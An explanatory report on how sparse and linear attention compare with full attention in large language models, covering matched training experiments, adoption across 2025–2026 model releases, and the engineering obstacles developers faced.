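Exact selection computes every attention score and keeps the highest-scoring tokens, so it makes no indexing mistakes, but it still lost 1.4 points. Even a perfect indexer can therefore lower a model's score if the model hasn't learned to work with fewer tokens, which helps explain why developers continue training after switching to sparse attention.

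To test longer reasoning, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 10 billion tokens of worked mathematics from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, the NSA model solved 14.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 9.2% for the full-attention model. The competition has only 30 problems, so the models differed by fewer than two problems on average, although each model attempted every problem 16 times.

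One of their findings conflicts with the later success of MSA. When they trained a block scorer with an additional loss in a 3-billion-parameter model, much as MSA does, the model had a higher final loss than with NSA. The safeguards that Lai and colleagues added, such as the warm-up with full attention, may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two methods in the same large model.

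### DeepSeek Sparse Attention at 744 billion parameters

DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) by converting a finished model with full attention. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, the first release with DSA, V3.2-Exp, performed as well on benchmarks as its full-attention predecessor. The comparison isn't exact, because the conversion included training on another 944 billion tokens, which could have offset some harm from sparse attention.

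Zhipu repeated the conversion with far less training. Its GLM-5 model has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The company first trained only the indexer on about 2.8 billion tokens, then trained the whole model with DSA on 20 billion. It compared the result with the full-attention version on texts of 128,000 tokens:

| Test, 128,000 tokens | Full attention | DSA |
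|---|---|---|
| Several lookups | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One key with several values | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

Zhipu then fine-tuned both versions on the same data and reports that they tied in training loss and on benchmarks. This is good evidence that a very large model can switch to learned selection with little loss in performance. The 3.3-point drop on HotpotQA calls for some caution, though NSA's gain on the same kind of question suggests that sparse attention doesn't generally cause such drops.

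DSA's indexer can consider every earlier token, but the layer attends only to those the indexer selects, so a mistake in selection removes information. *GLM-5*'s description of DSA as "lossless by construction" is therefore too strong. In Zhipu's own test on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, switching to DSA and training only the indexer lowered the RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 79.2 to 71.4. Another 150 billion tokens of training brought the score back to within 0.4 points of full attention. At 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the converted model scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher than the original.

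Zhipu also tested substitutes for full attention in GLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. It replaced full attention in half of the 40 layers and continued training on 190 billion tokens, in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The sliding windows covered 4,096 tokens. RepoQA tests whether a model can find a described function in a large body of code.

| Attention in the replaced layers | RULER, 64,000 | RULER, 128,000 | RepoQA, 64,000 | RepoQA, 128,000 |
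|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (no replacement) | 85.4 | 75.3 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Sliding windows in every second layer | 65.9 | 44.9 | 50.3 | 39.3 |
| Sliding windows in layers found by search | 83.7 | 69.6 | 62.3 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 76.8 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| Simplified Gated DeltaNet | 81.8 | 67.0 | 65.5 | 58.5 |

The figures at 128,000 tokens favor the baseline, which had trained on texts of that length. But alternating sliding windows also lost 19 points on each test at 64,000 tokens. This drop agrees with MiniMax's results for M2 and comes from a different company, model and training set.

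Performance depended heavily on which layers kept full attention. With the same windows and the same number of full-attention layers as the alternating arrangement, an arrangement found by search recovered most of the loss on RULER. Before any further training, the alternating arrangement scored 94.9 on texts of 4,000 tokens, which fit in the window, but 54.0 on texts of 8,000, where the searched arrangement scored 92.5. A trained model probably relies on particular layers to look up distant text, and alternating windows prevent some of those layers from doing so.

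The simplified Gated DeltaNet reuses the query, key and value matrices of the original model and omits the gates. Both linear designs lost accuracy in these conversions, but Kimi Linear, a hybrid that Moonshot trained from scratch, did better than full attention on long texts. A poor result after conversion is therefore weak evidence about how well a design works in a model trained with it from scratch.

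The compression that DeepSeek added in *DeepSeek-V4* could lose details that DSA would keep. As with Kimi K3, measuring the effect would require a full-attention version of the model trained the same way.

### The largest matched comparisons

GLM-5 is the largest matched comparison of sparse and full attention by parameter count. But its two versions shared almost all of their training, and the whole model was trained with DSA on only 0.07% of the 28.5 trillion tokens. The table shows the estimated training compute each experiment used with sparse attention switched on, assuming six operations per active parameter per token.

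| Experiment | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens with sparse attention | Compute with sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | 27 billion | 3 billion | 270 billion | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| MSA, early switch | 109 billion | 6 billion | 2.96 trillion | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MSA, late switch | 109 billion | 6 billion | 360 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| M2 with sliding windows | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | Hundreds of billions or more | Over $10^{22}$ |
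| GLM-5 with DSA | 744 billion | 40 billion | 20 billion | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

The early-switch MSA model, trained with about a third as much compute as GPT-3, is the largest matched test of a model that learned almost everything with sparse attention. GLM-5 is a test of the more practical question of whether a developer can train with full attention on short texts, where attention takes little compute, and switch to sparse attention before the model has to handle long ones.

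Each of these experiments covers only one model size, so none of them alone shows how the gap between sparse and full attention changes with size. Results for learned selection stay close to parity from 27 billion to 744 billion parameters, but the designs, data and tests all differ, and those differences could hide a gap that grew slowly within one design. Measuring that growth would require training the same sparse design and a full-attention baseline at several sizes.

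### Scaling curves up to 14 billion parameters

Two papers from September 2026, *CoWindow Attention* and the MassAlloc paper by Shi and colleagues, come from the same research group and use the same full-attention results, so they aren't independent. Each compares full attention, DSA, Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) and the group's own method in models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model trained first on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of 32,768. Total training data rose from 13.5 billion tokens for the smallest models to 332 billion for the largest.

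The papers plot perplexity against training compute but publish no fitted slopes. They do report the gaps at 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Perplexity gap to full attention, short texts | Perplexity gap, long texts | Compute saved, short texts | Compute saved, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWindow | None | Under 0.01 | 3.1% | 28.5% |
| MassAlloc | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 2.5% | 23.1% |

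A perplexity gap of 0.01 is tiny, equivalent to a loss difference of about 0.001 at a perplexity of 10. The largest model took roughly 500 times as much training compute as the smallest. Over that range, two designs that started with equal loss but had slopes of 0.050 and 0.048 would end up about 1.2% of the reducible loss apart, or 0.025 at a reducible loss of 2. If CoWindow also matched full attention at 0.6 billion parameters, as the plots suggest, their slopes must be almost the same.

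However, the first stage of training hardly tests sparse attention. On texts of 4,096 tokens, the average query in CoWindow attends to about half as many tokens as in full attention. In the second stage it attends to only 18% as many, but that stage used just 36 billion tokens for the largest model. Over both stages, CoWindow saved about 7% of the training compute. Each point on the curves also comes from a single run.

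MassAlloc is a narrower test because it still computes every attention score. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the skipped tokens would have received at most 0.006% of the attention on average, so near-identical perplexity is expected. This result provides no evidence about whether an indexer can find the right tokens without computing all the scores.

DSA and MoBA did worse. The table shows average scores for the 14-billion-parameter models. For both methods, the limit on how many tokens a query could attend to differed between the two papers, so each method appears twice.

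| Method | Token limit, short and long texts | Knowledge | Reasoning | RULER, 32,000 | RULER, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | None | 72.32 | 64.46 | 89.42 | 65.84 |
| CoWindow | 1,408 and 4,992 | 72.70 | 64.87 | 89.13 | 66.60 |
| MassAlloc | None | 72.48 | 64.66 | 89.45 | 65.75 |
| DSA | 352 and 1,248 | 70.23 | 63.28 | 87.67 | 64.05 |
| DSA | 256 and 256 | 70.11 | 62.04 | 87.59 | 63.05 |
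| MoBA | 1,536 and 5,120 | 70.58 | 59.71 | 87.17 | 61.52 |
| MoBA | 1,024 and 1,024 | 70.01 | 58.07 | 86.85 | 60.17 |

These are the only results here that compare learned or content-based selection with full attention across several sizes, and they are less favorable than the single-size tests. DSA could select far fewer tokens than the 2,048 that DeepSeek uses, because the researchers matched the methods by the computation needed to attend to the selected tokens. But the low limits can't fully explain the less favorable results, since cutting them by about four fifths in the second stage lowered the RULER scores at 32,000 tokens by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

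The DSA models also used multi-head latent attention, which DSA builds on, while the full-attention baseline used grouped-query attention. Zhipu found that this choice can matter even without sparsity. In its tests, latent attention scored 48.9 on BBH and grouped-query attention 53.3, and changing the optimizer closed only part of the gap. DSA's deficit at 14 billion parameters could therefore come partly from latent attention. DeepSeek and Zhipu added DSA to models already trained with full attention, whereas the DSA models in this comparison used it during their initial training.

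The absolute scores are another reason to treat these results with caution. The 14-billion-parameter model with full attention scored 78 on MMLU and 90 on GSM8K after 332 billion tokens. Lai and colleagues' full-attention model scored 67 and 76 after 3 trillion tokens. It has more than seven times as many total parameters, but fewer active ones. Different data and test prompts may account for some of the gap, but the papers don't explain it. Until another group reproduces the results, they deserve less weight than the range of model sizes would suggest.

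The group also continued training Qwen3-32B, an already trained model with 32 billion parameters, on 64 billion tokens with each of its own methods and with full attention. CoWindow's average scores stayed within 0.5 points of full attention's, and MassAlloc's within 0.6. These tests cover converting an existing model at one size and don't extend the scaling curves.

The sparse models here also did worse than full attention on the common-words test that revealed the weakness of M2's sliding windows. At 32,000 tokens and 14 billion parameters, full attention scored 75.7, CoWindow 72.6, DSA 69.3 and MoBA 67.4. A model has to combine evidence from the whole text to find the most common words, but a head that attends to a small part of the text gets only a sample. CoWindow did slightly better than full attention on a related test in which a few words are far more frequent than the rest, so a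 sample is probably enough to find them.

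## Which leading models use them, and what decides the choice

By late 2026, most new open-weight models used sparse attention, linear attention or both, and some of the largest had no full-attention layer. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the leading closed models do the same. Full attention lasted as long as it did because it needed little compute on short texts and the software for its substitutes was immature.

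### From GPT-3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The table lists well-known models by year. Its last column counts only the layers that move information between tokens. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* classifies most of these models by attention type, and his *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalog of open models, gives layer counts for several of them or their close derivatives.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Attention | Layers with full attention |
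|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Full and locally banded | 1 in 2 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Full | All |
| 2025 | MiniMax-01 | 456 billion | Lightning Attention and full | 1 in 8 |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 | 27 billion | Sliding windows and full | About 1 in 6 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss | 120 billion | Sliding windows and full | 1 in 2 |
| 2025 | Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet and full | 1 in 4 |
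| 2025 | MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | Full | All |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) | None |
| 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 billion | DSA | None |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | Mamba-2 and full | 1 in 6 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Compressed, partly with learned selection | None |
| 2026 | MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) and full | 1 in 20 |
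| 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Gated DeltaNet and full | 1 in 4 |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and full | About 1 in 4 |
| 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | KDA and DSA | None |

Some layers in DeepSeek-V4 cover the whole text, but they merge every 128 tokens into one entry, so they aren't counted as full attention in the table.

GPT-3, the oldest model in the table, already used sparse attention. Its paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describes layers that alternate between dense (full) attention and locally banded attention, in which each token attends only to a band of nearby tokens. The paper doesn't give the width of the band or compare the model with a fully dense version, so GPT-3 is not evidence that sparse attention works as well as full attention. Full attention in all 96 layers would have taken about 1.4% of the training compute,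 so restricting it in half of them saved at most 0.7%. OpenAI used the same alternation in gpt-oss, its open-weight model from August 2025, with a band of 128 tokens.

Of the leading models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, departs furthest from full attention because it combines linear attention with learned selection. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps K3's 69 KDA layers and replaces multi-head latent attention with DSA in the other 24. The indexer in those 24 layers selects up to 2,048 tokens for each query, so no layer uses full attention on longer texts. Distant text can still affect the output, because the indexer scans every earlier token and the KDA states retain some information from earlier text.

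The change makes the key-value cache larger, but the model reads less of it. Raschka's catalog puts K3's cache at 27 KiB per token, or 576 two-byte numbers in each of the 24 layers. K3.1 Pro uses 33 KiB because each layer also stores an index key of 128 numbers. To generate one token after a million others, K3 reads about 28 gigabytes. K3.1 Pro reads about 6 gigabytes of index keys and 57 megabytes for the selected tokens, or 4.5 times less in total.

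These models are typical of recent releases. Raschka's catalog contains 30 architectures dated between August 28 and November 23, 2026:

| Attention | Architectures |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 2 |
| Sliding windows and full attention | 11 |
| Linear attention or short convolutions, with some full attention | 6 |
| No full-attention layers | 11 |

The two models that use full attention throughout have 30 and 33 billion parameters. The group with no full attention includes models with over 700 billion parameters from Zhipu, Tencent, Meituan, Mistral and Moonshot. The catalog is one person's selection and includes several variants of the same model, so these counts show which designs are common but not their exact market share.

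Sliding windows remain popular even though they hurt the performance of MiniMax's M2 on long texts. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model from October 2026 uses them in 46 of its 62 layers. Sun offers a possible explanation for M2's trouble. He found that the attention heads that look up distant text form early in pretraining, and that further training can hardly move them. MiniMax added windows after these heads had formed, whereas a model trained with windows from the start can form the heads in the layers that keep full attention.

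### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed

Anyone can download an open-weight model, while companies offer Claude and GPT only through an interface (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Outsiders can count K3's layers in its configuration file, but for a closed model they depend on what the company publishes.

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the attention layouts of their current flagship models. OpenAI described GPT-3's attention layers in 2020, but did not disclose GPT-4's architecture or parameter count in its 2023 technical report. Google has described versions of Gemini as mixture-of-experts transformers without saying how many layers use full attention. Anthropic's safety reports on its Claude models don't describe the attention layers.

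The evidence about closed models is weak. OpenAI and Google both use sliding windows in their open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma 3, but a company may build its flagship differently. Sun, who had just abandoned sliding windows for M2, wrote that his team was "pretty surprised" by the structure of gpt-oss. A million-token context doesn't rule out full attention in some layers, since K3 offers one with full attention in 24 layers and a closed model could do the same.

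So leading open-weight models do use sparse and linear attention, but whether closed ones do is untested. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A model can therefore get close to the frontier without any full-attention layers.

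### Why full attention lasted so long

For years, replacing full attention could save only a small part of the computation in training. Llama 3.1, for example, has a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. At that length, the attention scores and sums add only about 4% to the rest of the computation. FlashAttention and its successors also kept making full attention faster without changing its output.

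Switching saves 4% of compute, so if a failed run means training the model again, a developer who sees more than about a 4% chance of failure should expect to use more compute overall. Small experiments can reduce this uncertainty, but Sun points out that harder tasks need far more experimental compute before a difference between two designs becomes statistically significant. Designs also respond differently to the training data and the optimizer, so an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result on today's.

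Attention takes a larger share of the computation in mixture-of-experts models, because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation outside attention but not within it. M2 uses 9.8 billion parameters per token, or about 19.6 billion operations. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, it has 62 layers with 48 query heads each. If each head has a length of 128, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the model at about 13,000 tokens, and about 15 times as much at M2's maximum of 192,000. For a model of GPT-3's shape, the two are equal at about 74,000 tokens.

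MiniMax still chose full attention for M2 in October 2025, mainly because of quality, though Sun also listed several engineering problems. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch*, which MiniMax helped write, called the decision pragmatic and not a rejection of the alternatives.

### The engineering obstacles and how far developers have solved them

In theory, linear attention becomes more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens. Sun reported that many linear designs were memory-bound even in training (the chip spent more time waiting for data than calculating), so much of the chip's capacity went unused and the real break-even point came at a longer length.

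Better kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip, have reduced this problem. Moonshot released its attention kernels with K3's weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). For text generation, vLLM's developers (2026) combined several steps of a KDA layer, including the state update and normalization, into a single kernel. Small delays add up because K3 goes through 69 KDA layers for every token. Writing such kernels has also become easier. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in the model's development.

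Sparse attention needed new kernels too. A simple program goes through the queries one by one and fetches the blocks each query selected, so it may fetch the same block thousands of times. MiniMax's kernel goes through the blocks instead, reading each one once for all the queries that selected it. MiniMax says its kernel is more than four times as fast as two open-source alternatives.

**Low-precision storage.** Developers save memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. A rounding error in a key-value cache affects only one token's entry, but errors in a linear-attention state can build up, as they probably did in Olmo Hybrid. Suppose an entry in the state is 1 and the layer adds 0.003 a thousand times. The result should be 4, but in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so each sum rounds back to 1 and the entry never changes.

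Sun reported that linear attention was far more sensitive to numerical precision than full attention. The usual remedy is to store the state with 32 bits per number. K3 seems to do this, since SemiAnalysis counts eight bytes of memory traffic for every number in a KDA state, which fits reading four bytes and writing four. This only works around the problem, but the extra memory is acceptable because the state doesn't grow with the text.

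With **prefix caching**, a server can reuse stored results when a new request begins with text it has already processed. This matters most for agents, which resend their whole history at every step. Moonshot reports that over 90% of the input tokens in coding work come from the cache. For K3, it charges $3.00 per million uncached input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. If 90% of the tokens are cached, the average price is $0.57 per million, less than a fifth of the uncached price.

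The server can't cut a KDA state back to the text two requests share, so to reuse all of that text it needs a copy saved exactly where the requests diverge. Each copy is large, so servers saved one only every few thousand tokens. If a server saves a copy every 4,000 tokens and two requests share their first 11,900, it can reuse 8,000 tokens and has to process the other 3,900 again.

vLLM's developers called this the hardest part of supporting K3. Their software used to allow matches only at the boundaries of large memory blocks. The new version can also save a state at a point inside a block and compares texts at much finer intervals. When a request matches, the server copies the saved state before adding new tokens, so the original stays available for other requests. The same method works for other hybrid models.

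In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Generating text is memory-bound, so checking eight tokens takes little longer than producing one. With full attention, the server just deletes the cache entries of rejected tokens. With linear attention, those tokens are already mixed into the state, so the server has to return to an earlier copy or rebuild it.

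LMSYS described this as "an open and unsolved problem" in November 2025. Eight months later, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reported that K3, which uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers, generated 118 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding and up to 370 with it, a speedup of up to 3.1 times. The speculative decoding used a draft model that guesses seven tokens at a time.

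Mixing layer types can also leave chips idle. Developers often place different layers on different chips, and on long texts the chips with full-attention layers take longer, so the others have to wait. MiniMax tried to even out the work by combining sliding-window and full attention within each layer of M2, but the model got worse at long texts.

Most of these obstacles affect linear attention more than learned selection. DSA and MSA keep an ordinary entry for every token, so the server can still reuse the beginning of a text or delete a rejected guess. This may be one reason DSA spread quickly. Raschka's catalog includes models from Zhipu, Tencent, Baidu, Mistral and Moonshot that use DSA, though none of these companies invented it.

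### What changed by 2026

Models began to work on much longer texts. An agent's context contains its instructions, the files it has read and the results of every action so far. In one test, MiniMax had M3 optimize a program for about 24 hours, and M3 made 1,959 tool calls. If each call and its result took 500 tokens, the full record would be almost a million tokens.

Developers now design for contexts of about a million tokens. Of the 30 recent architectures in Raschka's catalog, 19 list a context of about that length, and none of the 19 uses full attention in every layer. MiniMax says it developed MSA because more complex agent tasks needed longer contexts. It reports that at a million tokens, M3 processes prompts more than 9 times as fast as its predecessor and generates text more than 15 times as fast.

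Switching also became less risky. A developer who wants linear attention usually has to choose it before pretraining, when a mistake is most expensive. Learned selection can be added after pretraining, as DeepSeek and Zhipu did by converting finished models. Moonshot did the same with K3.1 Pro, which it post-trained from K3 without a new pretraining run. If such a conversion fails, the company still has the original model.

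MiniMax changed its main type of attention twice in less than two years. It used linear attention in seven of every eight layers in January 2025, returned to full attention in October 2025, and then used sparse attention in 57 of M3's 60 layers. M3's successor, from October 2026, uses sparse attention in all 60.

### What adoption says about cost and quality

Adoption is good evidence that a method saves money, because a company that runs a model for millions of users pays for the chips and would notice if the savings existed only in theory. Adoption is much weaker evidence that the method is as good as full attention. A slightly worse form of attention can still benefit a developer who uses the saved compute for more training, a longer context or lower prices. The motive is to save compute, as Sun makes clear by asking whether anyone with infinite compute "would even bother" with linear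 or sparse attention.

In its announcement of M3, MiniMax gives exact figures for speed and compute but says only that MSA matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities", without naming the exceptions.

K3.1 Pro also shows how hard it is to infer DSA's effect on quality from a finished product. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), the model scores about 55 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with about 44 for K3, and costs a third less to use. DSA may not be the cause of either improvement. Moonshot also greatly increased the compute for post-training, which could explain the higher score, and it may have cut the price for commercial reasons. The score shows only that any harm from DSA was smaller than the gain from the other changes.

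A decision not to use a method is just as ambiguous. Zhipu used KDA in 34 of the 45 attention layers of GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model from August 2026. Its larger GLM-5.4, from November, uses DSA and no linear attention. Zhipu may have found KDA less capable, or may have wanted to avoid the cost of pretraining another large model from scratch.

The companies that publish their designs may also be more willing than others to give up some quality to save compute. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A company short of compute benefits more from efficient attention than one with plenty of chips. The choices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would therefore be especially informative, but these companies haven't disclosed them.
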